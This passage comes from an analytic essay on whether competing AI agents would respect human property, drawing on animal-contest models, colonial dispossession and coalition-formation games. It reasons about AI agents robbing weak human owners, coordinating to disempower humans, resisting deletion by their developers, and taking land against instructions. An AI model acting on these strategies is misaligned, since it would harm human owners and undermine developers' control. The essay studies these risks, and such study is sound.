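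Uncertainty about which properties are guarded could protect weak owners better. If AI guards as strong as any attacker protect some human property, and attackers cannot tell which, an attacker loses 3 on average by attacking a guarded property and gains 3.86 by attacking an unguarded one. Attacks stop being worthwhile once guards protect more than 56 per cent of the properties, so the owners without guards would be safe too. If the guards always won, protecting 28 per cent would be enough.

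A weak owner could bluff, which costs less than hiring guards. In another of Maynard Smith and Parker's models, animals that look one size larger than they are, but behave according to their true size, can always spread if no other animal can detect the bluff. Animals that can see through bluffs may then spread too, although bluffing can persist where injuries are serious. Humans would probably struggle to keep up a bluff against AI agents that could inspect their networks, watch them by satellite or make small test attacks.

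### Penalties and the prospect of future weakness

Other agents could also protect weak owners by punishing takers, but they would have to do so reliably. If they punished only half of all seizures in the example, each punishment would have to reduce the taker's payoff by more than 7.72, nearly twice the value of the resource. Whether strong agents would organise such enforcement is a separate problem.

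Barnett suggested that AIs might protect humans because they expect to become obsolete themselves. Suppose an agent will hold 100 units when it becomes obsolete, and will lose them all if respect for weak owners has collapsed by then. If its own attack today makes that collapse 1 percentage point more likely, the agent gains 3.86 units from the attack and loses 1 unit on average. It has a selfish reason to hold back only if its attack makes collapse at least 3.86 percentage points more likely.

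In a world with thousands of agents, a single attack is unlikely to matter much. Fear of becoming weak later would be a much stronger motive to leave weak owners alone if other agents remembered who had robbed the weak and later refused to protect the robbers. The motive is also weaker for an agent that values the future less.

### Intruders with nothing to lose

So far the cost of losing, C, has been a fixed number, but Grafen (1987) pointed out in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests* that it depends on how everyone else behaves. In a population that respects ownership, an animal that wins a territory keeps it for a long time, so the value of winning, V, is high. An animal without a territory can only wait for one to fall vacant. If that hardly ever happens, it has almost nothing to lose by fighting, even if the fight might kill it. Respect for ownership therefore raises V and lowers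 C, which undermines the condition that sustains that respect, V < C.

Suppose an animal can expect 100 offspring if it wins a territory and 2 if it waits. If it fights and loses, it dies and has none. It does better to fight whenever its chance of winning is above 2 per cent. This is the same threshold as before, where C is the 2 offspring it gives up by losing and V is the 98 extra offspring it gains by winning.

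Grafen's argument needs three conditions.

1. Territories last for some time.
2. An animal needs a territory to reproduce.
3. Vacant territories are rare.

Small departures from these conditions weaken the argument only slightly. The speckled wood butterflies' patches of sunlight may be gone within two hours and meet none of the conditions, so respect for ownership might be stable among these butterflies even if it fails among animals with long-lasting territories.

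Grafen calls this the "desperado effect", which arises whenever a rule for settling disputes makes some individuals always lose. A rule that the larger animal wins has this problem if only winners reproduce, because the smallest adult can never win by following it. A rule that the older animal wins avoids the problem, because a young animal that risks its life in a fight also risks missing the contests it would win when it is older. A rule that always favoured the young would fail, because an old animal could expect no more wins.

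Evidence from insects fits this reasoning. Male fig wasps that emerge in the same fig fight dangerously over females. According to Leimar and McNamara, males across species injure each other more severely when fewer females emerge in a fig. When females are few, a male has little to gain by backing down and waiting for a better chance.

Kokko and colleagues objected that an owner that loses its territory becomes as badly off as the intruder was, so desperation gives both sides more reason to fight. In their model, populations without any respect for ownership were stable when animals without territories died young and found new territories slowly, while owners lived long. Grafen's argument therefore holds in some populations but not all. Having more reason to fight would do little to protect humans, since an owner that wins only 1 per cent of fights will usually lose however hard it fights.

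### Which AI agents would be desperate

Power stations and land satisfy Grafen's first condition because they last for decades. Computer chips satisfy it less well because they soon become obsolete. The second condition holds for an agent that can grow only by owning machines, but not for one that can rent computers and earn a living from its work. The third would hold only once others had claimed everything within reach, including the unused sunlight and minerals in space. It would hold more strongly if the owners were AI agents that never died, because they would leave no vacancies.

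The most desperate agents would probably be new ones that arrive late, with no capital and no way to borrow any. An older agent could be in a similar position if it no longer earned enough to pay for its computers, or if its developer were about to delete it. In a Malthusian economy, where most agents barely cover their running costs, many could be close to being unable to pay for their computers.

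Grafen's argument concerns what selection favours, so an individual agent might still accept deletion if its developers had trained it to. But agents that accepted deletion would leave few successors. If even a few others fought and won, later generations would descend mostly from them.

Desperate agents would usually be weak themselves, so they would have the most reason to attack the weakest owners. Grafen expects animals without territories to do the same, briefly testing several owners, retreating from most and saving their one serious fight for the weakest. These intruders would be avoiding owners that could beat them, but an observer who saw so many retreat might conclude that they respected ownership.

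Observers could make the same mistake about AI agents. If agents approached human companies and banks for years and always withdrew when challenged, they might respect property, or they might be looking for the easiest target or waiting until they were stronger. Their record would be better evidence of respect if they had also left alone owners they knew could not resist.

Giving poor agents something to lose would make them less dangerous. In the territorial example, when the value of waiting is 2, a fight becomes worthwhile at a 2 per cent chance of winning. Raising that value to 20 raises the threshold to 20 per cent. A wage or a grant of capital could give AI agents something to lose. However, a grant for every new copy would reward copying, and so would a basic income that included AI agents. Grants would also not deter a strong agent that was almost certain to win.

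Humans could become desperate too. If AI agents always took what humans had and left them nothing, humans would lose little by resisting, even with a 1 per cent chance of success. Their resistance would hardly deter the takers, since a taker gains 3.86 from an owner that fights and 4 from one that surrenders. Desperate humans would deter takers only if they could destroy the resource or do the attacker much more damage.

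### When retaliation protects an owner

*Evolutionary routes to stable ownership* (Hare, Reeve and Blossey, 2016) studies a strategy called "Restraint With Retaliation". It uses a version of the tug-of-war game, in which rivals compete for a larger share of a resource, and assumes that both sides fight equally well but may hold different amounts. The strategy is evolutionarily stable when one side holds only moderately more than the other, but it fails when the difference is large enough.

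Humans would meet the condition on holdings only briefly. If AI agents started with a hundredth of what humans hold and doubled their holdings every year, they would have a hundred times as much as humans after about 13 years. The two sides' holdings would be within a factor of two of each other for only two of those years. Humans would also need to stay as strong as the AI agents, which is much less likely.

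Respect for ownership can also spread by imitation. In one simulation, 100 agents compete for resources along a line, and the agent nearest to a new resource becomes its owner. Another agent, chosen at random, may then challenge the owner. Occasionally, an agent copies the strategy of the highest earner it can see. When resources appeared mostly near the middle of the line and owning more of them added little benefit, agents first learned to share and later came to respect owners, even though most agents then received very little.

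Grafen would expect the poor agents to rebel, but these agents copied the rich instead of considering their own prospects. A fight also did them the same harm however poor they were. These two features might make respect for property more durable than his argument suggests. But in the simulation, owners and intruders fought on equal terms. If intruders nearly always won against human owners, the highest earners would often be takers, and other agents would copy them.

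*Punish the thief* (Hinsch and Komdeur, 2017) is more encouraging for weak owners, because in its model defence can work even when it saves none of the resource. The model simulated 1,000 animals, half of them with territories. In each round, an animal without a territory either looked for food on common land or tried to steal from one of 20 territories it knew. The owner could attack the thief, and each was equally likely to win the fight. Animals that gathered more food and lost less in fights left more offspring, who inherited their behaviour with occasional mutations.

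When thieves could not adapt to individual owners, defence evolved only if fights did very little harm. When thieves could remember which owners had attacked them, owners became much more aggressive and theft fell to a low level, even if fights were harmful. Small differences in how much owners fought were enough to start this process. Thieves gained by avoiding the owners who fought more, which made fighting more worthwhile. The same thing happened even when a successful defence did not reduce what the thief took, so that defence worked purely as punishment.

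This might seem to suit humans, who would rarely stop an AI agent from taking something. But a thief learns caution only if resistance costs it something. Let T be what it takes from an owner that gives in and S what it takes from one that fights, and let K be what the fight costs the thief. In Hinsch and Komdeur's equations, the thief's caution towards owners that fight is proportional to

T − S + K

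If a resource is worth 4 and the loser of a fight loses 10, a thief that fights an equally strong owner can expect to take 2 instead of 4 and to lose 5 in the fight. The owner's resistance leaves the thief 7 worse off on average. If the owner wins only 1 per cent of fights, the thief's expected takings fall by 0.04 and it loses 0.1 on average, which leaves it 0.14 worse off. By this measure, AI agents would be only a fiftieth as cautious towards human owners this weak as towards their equals.

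The model also assumes that a thief takes only part of what an owner has. The owner keeps its territory and can attack again, so fighting can prevent later thefts even if it loses the owner food today. Hinsch and Komdeur exclude cases where a thief seizes the whole territory, so their result could apply to an agent that kept diverting a little electricity from a human power station, but not to one that took the station.

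Thieves also became less cautious when fighting harmed owners much more than thieves, unless thieves could adjust their behaviour with little or no loss. Respect for property returned when a tenth of the population were tough owners, who lost only a fifth as much as other owners in a fight and so could fight often. Thieves then had more reason to learn which owners to avoid, and ordinary owners gained by fighting too.

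A few humans with strong AI guards might teach AI agents to check an owner's defenses. Other humans would benefit only if they could also hurt an attacker. Otherwise, the agents would learn to avoid the guarded owners and rob the rest.

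## Colonial competition for indigenous land

European colonisation is the closest human precedent for several strong parties competing over land that weaker people held. It offers evidence on whether competition makes strong parties take land that each would have bought or left alone if it had no rivals. Governments competed for territory to rule, while settlers competed for land to farm, and governments often tried to restrain the settlers.

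*Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow and colleagues, 2021) compared the historical lands of indigenous nations in the contiguous United States with the lands they hold now. Together these nations have lost 93.9 per cent of their area, or 98.9 per cent if land that several nations shared is counted once for each of them. About 42 per cent of the nations have no recognised land. The others hold, on average, 2.6 per cent of what they once had. Their present land tends to be hotter and drier than their historical land and is less likely to lie over oil or gas.

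Farrell and colleagues mapped the historical lands by county, so a nation that used part of a county counts as having held all of it. This overstates the loss, while gaps in the records of smaller nations understate it, but neither problem is likely to change the overall finding. However, the figures measure only how much land indigenous nations lost, and a single expanding power with no rivals could have taken just as much. Better evidence about the effect of rivalry comes from places where the number of competitors changed, or where they became more afraid of each other.

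### The partition of Africa

Until about 1880, European governments mostly refused to expand inland from their trading posts on the African coast. *Endogenous Colonial Borders* (Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet, 2024) describes how traders, missionaries and local officials kept asking for the means to expand, and ministers turned them down because large territories of uncertain value would cost too much to run. In the early 1880s the major powers began to fear that others would shut them out. British agents signed an average of 0.9 treaties a year with African rulers between 1808 and 1883, and 59 a year over the next ten years. European states had claimed 22 per cent of the interior by 1887, 58 per cent by 1895 and 90 per cent by 1902.

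*The Partition of Africa* (Koponen, 1993) attributes this rush largely to uncertainty. Some explorers promised vast fortunes in Central Africa, while others thought it had nothing to sell. Few politicians believed the most glowing reports, but they could not rule them out, and a rival that arrived first might close the market. Britain and Germany were especially worried about France and Portugal, which tried to extend high tariffs to their African territories. Both the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, and the British foreign secretary, Lord Rosebery, compared what they were doing to prospectors' "pegging out claims".

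Fear alone can have this effect. Suppose two powers each earn 8 a year from trade with a territory that neither rules. Ruling it would cost 5 a year and let the ruler shut the other power out. A power without a rival would leave the territory alone, because ruling it would cut its earnings from 8 to 3. But if a power thinks its rival is more than 62.5 per cent likely to claim the territory first, waiting is worth less than 3 on average, so it does better to claim the territory at once. One power then earns 3 and the other nothing, although both could have gone on earning 8. Neither power's calculation includes the inhabitants' losses.

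Britain's move into what is now Botswana fits this pattern. According to the Botswana newspaper Mmegi, Germany established itself in Namibia in 1884, and Britain feared that further German expansion east would obstruct British trade. Britain then told Germany that it wanted the territory.

Individuals could also draw a reluctant government into colonization. The book chapter *Inadvertent Annexation in East Africa* quotes Carl Peters, the founder of German East Africa, who later wrote that the German government had done everything it could to prevent the colony. Peters had reason to exaggerate his own role, but Koponen agrees that Bismarck had long resisted acquiring colonies, and thinks the map of Africa would look different if explorers, traders and soldiers had not acted first.

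Fourteen states met in Berlin from November 1884 to February 1885 to discuss trade and shipping in Africa, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference, 26 February 1885*. No ruler from south of the Sahara took part. Paine and colleagues show that the delegates settled borders only around the Congo, though many people believe they divided up the whole continent.

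The delegates did agree on rules for new claims, which appear in "The World and Japan" Database's *General Act of the Berlin Conference*. A power that took new land on the African coast had to notify the others so that they could press any claims of their own. It also had to maintain enough authority there to protect existing rights and, where agreed, free trade, a duty that became known as *effective occupation*. This rule covered only coasts and was vague even there, so the risk of losing territory by delaying occupation may not explain the rush. In practice, the powers accepted treaties with African rulers as proof of a claim, although Europeans rarely governed the areas these treaties covered.

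Rivalry among colonial powers made treaties with African rulers valuable, because a power that had a treaty with a king could claim all the land he ruled. Each power therefore tried to find out how far its treaty partners' kingdoms extended. Paine and colleagues find that older political frontiers directly affected 66 of Africa's 107 colonial borders. For example, when Germany learned that a straight-line border put part of Rwanda on the Congo side, it argued for the kingdom's historical limits, which gave Germany more land. African rulers gained some influence over where borders ran, but they signed away control of their foreign affairs and soon lost most of their remaining independence.

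Colonial powers did not always take the farms in the territories they claimed. In much of West Africa, farmers kept their land under colonial rule, while settlers in Kenya and Southern Rhodesia took a great deal of land. The partition of Africa is therefore better evidence about political control than about land ownership.

Koponen doubts that respect for weaker peoples' rights explains much of the powers' earlier reluctance. Britain had long controlled most of the accessible regions informally, which was cheaper than ruling them. The partition therefore suggests that competition can make an indifferent party take what it would otherwise have ignored, but it is weaker evidence about parties that hold back on principle.

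European manufacturers also wanted new markets, especially during the slump in prices and profits from 1873 to 1896, which helped drive the partition. An industrial power without rivals might eventually have reached the interior too. But fear of being shut out by rivals better explains the speed of the partition and the conquest of areas where nobody had found anything valuable.

Concern for Africans did little to slow the process, and sometimes encouraged it. Missionaries and opponents of the slave trade often argued that Africa needed European intervention. At Berlin, the powers promised to "watch over the preservation of the native tribes" in the Congo basin, but the article containing this promise set no penalty for breaking it. King Leopold II of Belgium, who gained most of the basin, then ran a system of forced rubber collection in which a vast number of people died.

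### Settlers who outran their governments

In 1763 Britain declared all the land west of the Appalachian Mountains off limits to white settlers, but settlers and speculators ignored the ban. George Washington told his agents to buy as much western land as possible and keep it secret, according to a London Review of Books article by the historian Eric Foner, who was reviewing a book on the subject by the legal scholar Stuart Banner. In 1767 Washington wrote to one agent, William Crawford, that the ban was only temporary and that anyone who failed to mark out good land now, before others settled it, would never get another chance.

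The British government wanted to limit settlers' land purchases partly because it paid for much of the fighting that settlers started, as Candela and Geloso point out in *Trade or raid* (2020). It declared purchases made without its approval void, but enforcing this along such a long frontier was expensive.

Governments often ended up accepting what settlers had done. In 1768 British officials moved the boundary west by buying Shawnee hunting land from the Iroquois. After independence, Congress passed several laws that let squatters buy the public land they occupied, and in 1841 it made this a general right.

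In Australia, the governor of New South Wales restricted settlement in 1829 to nineteen counties around Sydney. British mill owners wanted more wool and sheep needed a lot of grass, so graziers drove their flocks past the boundary to claim the best land before others did. The colonial government could not police such a large area. In 1836 it began to sell licences to these squatters for £10 a year, and from 1847 they could get leases of up to fourteen years. Graziers who had respected the boundary lost the best grass to those who had not, and learned that the government might not enforce the next boundary either.

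The licence fees did not go to the Aboriginal owners, because colonial law did not recognise their ownership. Even a settler who wanted to buy land from them could not get a valid title. In 1835 John Batman claimed to have bought a large area around what is now Melbourne from Aboriginal elders. The elders probably did not understand the deal as a sale, but the governor's reason for rejecting it was that the land belonged to the Crown. Adhikari (2020), in *We will utterly destroy them*, notes that colonisers used the idea that land had no owners against rival powers as well as against the inhabitants.

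Competition helps explain why settlers hurried to take indigenous land, though they would have wanted it even without competitors. It also helps explain why one person's restraint did so little for the owners. If Washington had stayed out of the western land market, other speculators would have bought the same land.

### Buying land under the buyer's rules

Britain recognised the Maori as owners of all the land in New Zealand. *Conquest by Contract* (Banner, 2000) reports that the Maori owned over 60 million acres in 1800 and only 7 million in 1911. The colonial government confiscated a few million of the lost acres after wars in the mid-1800s, and settlers and the government bought the rest. Yet the Maori ended up nearly as poor as Aboriginal Australians or North American Indians.

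Historians have usually blamed either imprudent sellers or dishonest buyers. Banner accepts that both existed, but argues that the Maori would still have been much poorer even if everyone had been honest and well informed. The colonial government controlled the rules of the land market and kept changing them in ways that lowered the price. Banner focuses on those about who could buy, who could sell and who paid to set up the market.

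For some of the century, only the government was allowed to buy Maori land. Suppose an owner would sell a plot for 20, and two settlers would pay up to 100 and 90 for it. If the settlers bid against each other, the price will rise to about 90. If the law bars them from bidding, the government can buy the plot for little more than 20 and resell it to one of them. Competition between buyers would have helped the Maori, so banning it transferred wealth from them to the colonists.

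Private buyers gained access to tribal land in the 1860s, but at about the same time the government set up a land court that replaced tribal ownership with titles in the names of individuals, who could sell without the rest of the tribe's agreement. This made it much harder for a tribe to refuse an offer or hold out for a higher price. Owners also had to pay for surveys and court hearings, and some sold land to cover these costs.

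In his later book on North America, Banner argues that settlers acquired land through a mixture of purchase and coercion, and that coercion increased over time. Early colonists bought land partly because they were too weak to seize it. After independence, the United States at first claimed that nations which had sided with Britain had forfeited their land. This led to expensive wars, and by the 1790s the government had gone back to buying. In 1823 the Supreme Court ruled that Indians had a "right of occupancy" rather than full ownership.

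Foner thinks the book understates the role of force. Banner writes that much more land was bought than conquered, but gives no figures to support this. Some of the largest purchases also followed military defeats. For example, the United States paid for most of Ohio and Indiana after its army won the Battle of Fallen Timbers in 1794. Foner's objection seems right, since the sellers in these cases were under threat.

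### When rivalry protected the owners

Rivalry between Britain and France gave indigenous nations bargaining power, because both sides wanted them as allies. Early in the war that began in 1754, the Delaware chief Shingas offered to help the British if his people could keep their land in the upper Ohio Valley. The British commander, Edward Braddock, refused, and the Delawares joined the French. A mostly Native American force then routed Braddock's army and killed him, a defeat that Adhikari attributes to Braddock's arrogance.

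Indigenous nations also learned to get better prices. By the 1760s, according to the London Review of Books, one colonial land dealer complained that it was very difficult to get land from Indians "without paying too much for it".

They lost much of this power over the next twenty years. France gave up its claims on the North American mainland, and after American independence, rule from London gave way to governments that answered to voters who wanted Indian land. In Canada, Britain still needed indigenous allies against the United States. Candela and Geloso report that conflicts there were fewer and less intense than in the United States until Canada became self-governing in 1867.

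Rivalry with France cannot fully explain Britain's earlier restraint, because Britain announced its ban on western settlement several months after France had given up its claims. By then an alliance of indigenous nations around the Great Lakes was attacking British forts, and the cost of fighting the land's owners was probably an important reason for the ban.

African rulers had less to gain from European rivalry. The European powers settled most of their African disputes by negotiation and seldom needed African armies to fight one another. Ethiopia did better than most because it could buy modern rifles from several European countries. It defeated an Italian invasion in 1896 and remained independent. Competition among stronger powers seems to protect weaker owners mainly when the rivals need the owners' help or are willing to arm them.

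### The Acadians and the Mi'kmaq

French colonists called Acadians lived peacefully beside the Mi'kmaq, an indigenous people, for more than a century around the Bay of Fundy in what are now Nova Scotia and New Brunswick. The Acadians were strong enough to attack, since by 1755 they numbered about 16,000 and were well armed, while the Mi'kmaq numbered 2,500 at most. Much of the land the Mi'kmaq used was suitable for farming.

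Candela and Geloso argue that peace lasted mainly because the Acadians would have had to fight their own wars. France and Britain took turns ruling the region, collected almost no taxes there and provided little military support. The Mi'kmaq moved around easily and knew the land better, so even a war that the Acadians won could have left them with heavy losses. Anderson and McChesney used similar reasoning to explain why battles replaced treaties in the United States. In Quebec, by contrast, the French crown sent 1,200 soldiers in 1665 to defend a colony of 3,215 people, and the soldiers campaigned against the Mohawks.

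Both communities also made decisions by near-unanimous agreement. Acadian heads of households met in parish assemblies, and the leaders of Mi'kmaq groups had to agree on matters of war, peace and trade. A few families that expected to gain from a war could not easily commit everyone else to it.

The Acadians avoided the main source of conflict by making new farmland. They built dykes about five feet high along the coast, with gates that let fresh water drain out of the salt marshes and kept the sea out. They left the wooded uplands to the Mi'kmaq, who hunted there. The whole community built and maintained the dykes, so a settler who provoked a war risked everyone's investment. The delegates who negotiated with the Mi'kmaq also settled disputes among the Acadians, which helped them restrain such settlers.

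The two peoples also traded farm produce, cloth and tools for furs and game, and some intermarried. Trade alone does not explain the peace, because the fur trade was much larger in places such as Quebec and New York, where settlers and indigenous nations often fought.

Restraint does not seem to have slowed the Acadians' growth. Candela and Geloso estimate that income per person in Acadia in 1701 was at least 66 per cent higher than in Quebec. Between 1710 and 1755 the Acadian population grew by 4.7 per cent a year, compared with 2.6 per cent in Massachusetts. If both rates had continued, the Acadians would eventually have outnumbered their neighbours.

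But Massachusetts was far larger, and settlers in New England wanted the Acadians' farms. In 1755 British forces led by the governor of Massachusetts began to deport the Acadians without clear support from London. They removed at least 7,000 people, and thousands more fled. The settlers who replaced the Acadians were much less restrained and had the backing of a government and an army. Officials often sided with these settlers in land disputes, broke promises to the Mi'kmaq and set up reserves that they gradually reduced in size. The Acadians lost their land because a stronger neighbour took it, not because they had given up their restraint or grown too slowly.

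Candela and Geloso suggest that Europeans could have settled North America more peacefully if governments had been less able to serve people who wanted land. But Adhikari describes settlers in Australia, southern Africa and California who organised killings themselves, often far from the centres of government, although colonial states usually supported them in some way. A weak state may therefore help keep the peace only when settlers have other reasons not to fight.

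The marshes may have been the most important of those reasons. They let the Acadians expand without displacing anyone, so the Acadians gave up little by respecting Mi'kmaq land. This could not have lasted forever, because the supply of marsh was limited and a population growing at 4.7 per cent a year doubles about every fifteen years. AI agents would be in a similar position if they could grow by using sunlight and minerals that nobody owned. Restraint would be harder for them once those ran short.

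### What carries over to AI agents

In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo compares competing AIs to colonial powers. He thinks it's plausible that several AI groups will compete, but expects them to coordinate to disempower humans, so that to humans they would look much like a single AI. He points out that colonial powers constantly fought one another, as did members of the same conquistador expeditions, and this did not save the people they conquered.

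Another commenter suggests that AI agents might agree on how to divide resources and leave humans out of the negotiations, as the European powers left out most Africans at the Berlin Conference. A third replies that AI agents could trade with humans, and would not necessarily find it easier to coordinate with each other than with humans. Colonial history includes examples of both cooperation and exclusion. Indigenous nations gained from European rivalry while they could offer help in a war, and usually lost once the rivals could settle their disputes without them.

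Peters and the Australian squatters acted against their governments' wishes, but the governments accepted the results because they found them useful or too expensive to reverse. A company whose AI agent took human land against instructions might likewise apologise and keep the land, especially if a competitor would otherwise get it.

Epidemics killed much of the indigenous population of the Americas, which weakened resistance and left some indigenous nations with more land than they could use. Competition between AI agents would not by itself cause a similar population collapse, so the American figures may overstate how much humans would lose. However, Europeans conquered most of Africa without a collapse on that scale.

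AI agents could multiply much faster than settlers, but they would not each need a farm. Many could run in a single building, and they might want only a small part of the land humans own. In the Americas, what the newcomers wanted made a large difference. Foner notes that the English displaced indigenous peoples more thoroughly than the Spanish or French, who brought fewer settlers and were more interested in labour and trade. AI agents that wanted only land and energy would be more like the English.

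The most hopeful difference is that humans make AI agents. The Mi'kmaq had no say in what the settlers of Massachusetts wanted, whereas developers can train AI agents to respect human property, and humans own the computers that the agents run on. But the people who control AI agents may themselves want what others own. Colonial assemblies paid their royal governors' salaries and, according to Candela and Geloso, often withheld them until the governors complied with the assemblies' wishes, even against direct orders from London. A government that relied on AI companies for most of its revenue could find those companies just as hard to restrain.

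## Rules and coalitions among the strongest agents

The European powers that partitioned Africa settled most of their disputes with one another by negotiation while they took control of the people who lived there. Strong AI agents might likewise keep the peace among themselves while robbing humans. Hanson has argued since 1994 that they would have a selfish reason not to rob humans, because a law that protects everyone's property also protects theirs.

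### Why robbers might fear being next

In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson asks why short people do not kill all the tall people tonight. They might well win if they could coordinate, but blond people might be the next victims, and nobody knows where the killing would end. The old people in Barnett's example are protected from robbery for the same reason.

Organising such a robbery takes a lot of effort, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile. After one robbery, the next is easier to organise, and each robber has more reason to fear becoming a victim. Victims who live and work among the robbers are also harder to surprise, because they hear about the plan early. They can then retaliate or suggest a different group to rob, and their friends and business partners suffer if the plan succeeds.

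Hanson wants AIs to work, lend and trade under the same institutions as humans. He advises against banishing them to space or taxing them especially heavily, because violence is more common between groups that live apart. In *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares living among much more capable AIs to retiring abroad. A retiree has few skills to offer, so the locals' respect for property matters much more than whether they share the retiree's values.

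*Chalmers Reply #2* proposes strong legal enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts, so that older generations can save and pay younger ones to stay loyal. Hanson notes that people in rich countries usually keep such promises even to unrelated retirees, though crime, fraud, taxation and very high inflation sometimes reduce what retirees receive. So humans could keep their legal rights and still lose much of their property's value.

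Barnett warns that AIs would weaken their own property rights by robbing humans, an argument that does not depend on AIs caring about humans or trading with them. Guive argues in *The case for AI property rights* that secure property is a focal point, an arrangement that people keep to because they expect others to do the same. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated. The promise protects humans only as long as those who hold most of the power keep it.

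### Whether the law could leave humans out

*Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, objects that AIs could respect one another's property without respecting anyone else's. Two AIs might agree that neither will touch the other's things without a trade, but that agreement would not require them to treat most of Earth as human property. An AI that robbed humans might not get a reputation as a thief among AIs, just as a farmer does not get one for taking eggs from his hens.

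A rule that protects AIs' property but not humans' could be clear, like the one that protected settlers' land in the United States but not that of Indian nations. Hanson's best reply is that AIs can have claims on property that humans own. Suppose humans own a power station worth 100, an AI bank has lent them 60 against it, and an AI-run factory has paid 10 in advance for its electricity. An agent that seizes the station and ignores these claims takes 70 from other AIs and only 30 from humans. But if it repays the loan and delivers the electricity, the other AIs lose nothing and have no reason to object. Shared institutions therefore protect humans less when the agent taking their property honors other AIs' claims on it.

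A more serious problem for Hanson's argument is that AIs might be able to trust each other more than humans can. Short people cannot be sure that other short people will stop after one massacre, but AIs might be able to inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others can verify their honesty, or jointly build a third AI to represent them both. If these methods worked, AIs could make a credible agreement to rob only humans. Humans probably could not join such an agreement, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

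Nobody knows whether advanced AIs could verify one another in this way. If they can't, they would still fear being next, but that fear would not necessarily protect the weakest.

### Coalitions without binding promises

*Coalition Formation in Nondemocracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2007) models a society in which nobody can make a binding promise. Each member has a fixed amount of power. Any group with more than half of the total power can expel the others and divide all the resources among its own members in proportion to their power. A group with more than half of the remaining power can then do the same.

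A coalition can take over if it meets two conditions. It must be *winning*, meaning it has more than half of the power, and *self-enforcing*, meaning no smaller group inside it could take over from the rest and then stay together. If several coalitions meet both conditions, the one with the least total power forms, because each of its members gets a larger share. If none does, everybody stays.

Suppose three AI agents called Ash, Beech and Cedar have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two could expel the third. But if Ash and Beech expelled Cedar, Beech would have 4 of the remaining 7 units of power and could expel Ash. Ash foresees this and refuses to join Beech. In every pair, the weaker agent has the same reason to refuse, so all three stay.

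If humans join as a fourth party, with a power of either 1.1 or 0.1, pairs still fail because the stronger member would expel the weaker. The table shows which groups of three would be stable.

| Coalition | If humans have 1.1 | If humans have 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ash, Beech and humans | Holds together: Beech has 4 of 8.1 | Fails: Beech has 4 of 7.1 |
| Ash, Cedar and humans | Fails: Cedar has 5 of 9.1 | Fails: Cedar has 5 of 8.1 |
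| Beech, Cedar and humans | Holds together: Cedar has 5 of 10.1 | Fails: Cedar has 5 of 9.1 |
| Ash, Beech and Cedar | Holds together: Cedar has 5 of 12 | Holds together: Cedar has 5 of 12 |

Every group that holds together also has enough power to win. When humans have a power of 1.1, they form a coalition with Ash and Beech, the least powerful of the three coalitions that would work, and it expels Cedar, the strongest agent. Ash can safely join because it and the humans have a combined power of 4.1, just enough to stop Beech. When humans have a power of 0.1, they are too weak to help Ash against Beech, so the three AI agents expel them.

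This weakens Hanson's slippery-slope argument. Ash, Beech and Cedar can rob humans without endangering themselves, because no two of them trust each other enough to rob the third. Each fears that if it helped rob another, it would be robbed next. That fear protects the three from one another, but it doesn't protect the humans.

Humans are useful to Ash and Beech only while human power is greater than the gap between the two agents. If the agents' power doubled every year and human power stayed at 1.1, the gap would exceed human power after about seven weeks. The three agents would then expel the humans if Cedar were still present. If Cedar had already been expelled, Beech could take everything.

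A strong agent might sometimes want to make humans stronger. Suppose humans have 0.1 and Beech gives them half a unit of its own power. Ash then has 3, Beech 3.5 and humans 0.6, so the three can form a coalition against Cedar. Beech's share of all resources rises from a third to about 49 per cent. The model does not allow such gifts, but *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games* (Rowat and Kerber, 2014) mentions a similar practice among companies, which transfer patents to other firms to help them compete with a shared rival.

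Strong agents may also have reason to weaken themselves. If Cedar could credibly cut its own power from 5 to 3.5 in the case where humans have 1.1, the workable coalition with the least total power would be Ash, Cedar and humans, and Beech would be the victim. In a later model with no fixed end, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin find that members of a junta may try to reduce their power so that others will keep them.

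Among agents of nearly equal power, only coalitions of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on are self-enforcing. In a group of ten, the seven weakest would expel the three strongest. Even the strongest AI agents could therefore find these coalitions dangerous and might prefer a general law, if they could find a way to enforce one.

All of these results require agents to look ahead. In the later model, agents that care little about the future behave more as the economist Gordon Tullock expected, with juntas giving way to rule by one person. Ash might join Beech for a quick gain even though Beech would soon expel it. An agent in a fast-growing economy could be this impatient because resources it gets today soon multiply.

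The basic model also ignores the power that winners gain from what they take. *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation* finds that coalitions can stop being self-enforcing once power depends on resources. For example, if Ash and Beech expelled Cedar, divided its 5 units in proportion to their own power, and gave the humans nothing, Beech would have 6.9 of the total 13.1 and could expel everyone else. AI agents would probably face this problem, because captured factories and computers would make them stronger.

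### When stronger groups leave others alone

*Pillage and property* (Jordan, 2006) studies games in which power depends on wealth and any group can always rob a less powerful group without losing anything. In one version, a group's power equals its total wealth.

Jung (2008) explains in *Spatial Pillage Game* that, under these rules, robbery is impossible only if one player has all the wealth or two players have half each. If players foresee what a robbery would lead to, many more divisions can last, namely those in which every share is either zero or a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on.

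Suppose one agent has half the wealth and two others have a quarter each. The richest agent could rob one of the others, but it would then have three quarters and could rob the last one too. The last agent knows this, so it helps defend the victim. Together they have half the wealth, which is exactly enough to resist. In this case, the fear of being robbed next protects the weak, as Hanson expects.

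A self-interested AI agent has reason to defend humans only if it fears that whoever robs them could rob it next. Suppose one agent has half of the wealth, a second has three eighths, and humans have the remaining eighth. If the second agent robs the humans, the two agents have half each and neither can rob the other. The first agent therefore has no reason to defend the humans.

Humans would be safe if the second agent had only a quarter and a third agent had an eighth, because that third agent would be the next target after them. More generally, every lasting division in this game has at least two owners tied for the smallest share, because the shares could not otherwise add up to one, so a single weakest owner is never safe. Humans would therefore need an ally about as weak as themselves, perhaps an obsolete AI.

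The protection depends on an exact balance, which growth would quickly upset. If the richest agent's share rose from 50 to 51 per cent, it could rob all the others at once. Real fights use up resources and have uncertain outcomes, so small differences would matter less than in Jordan's game, but a steadily growing difference would eventually matter.

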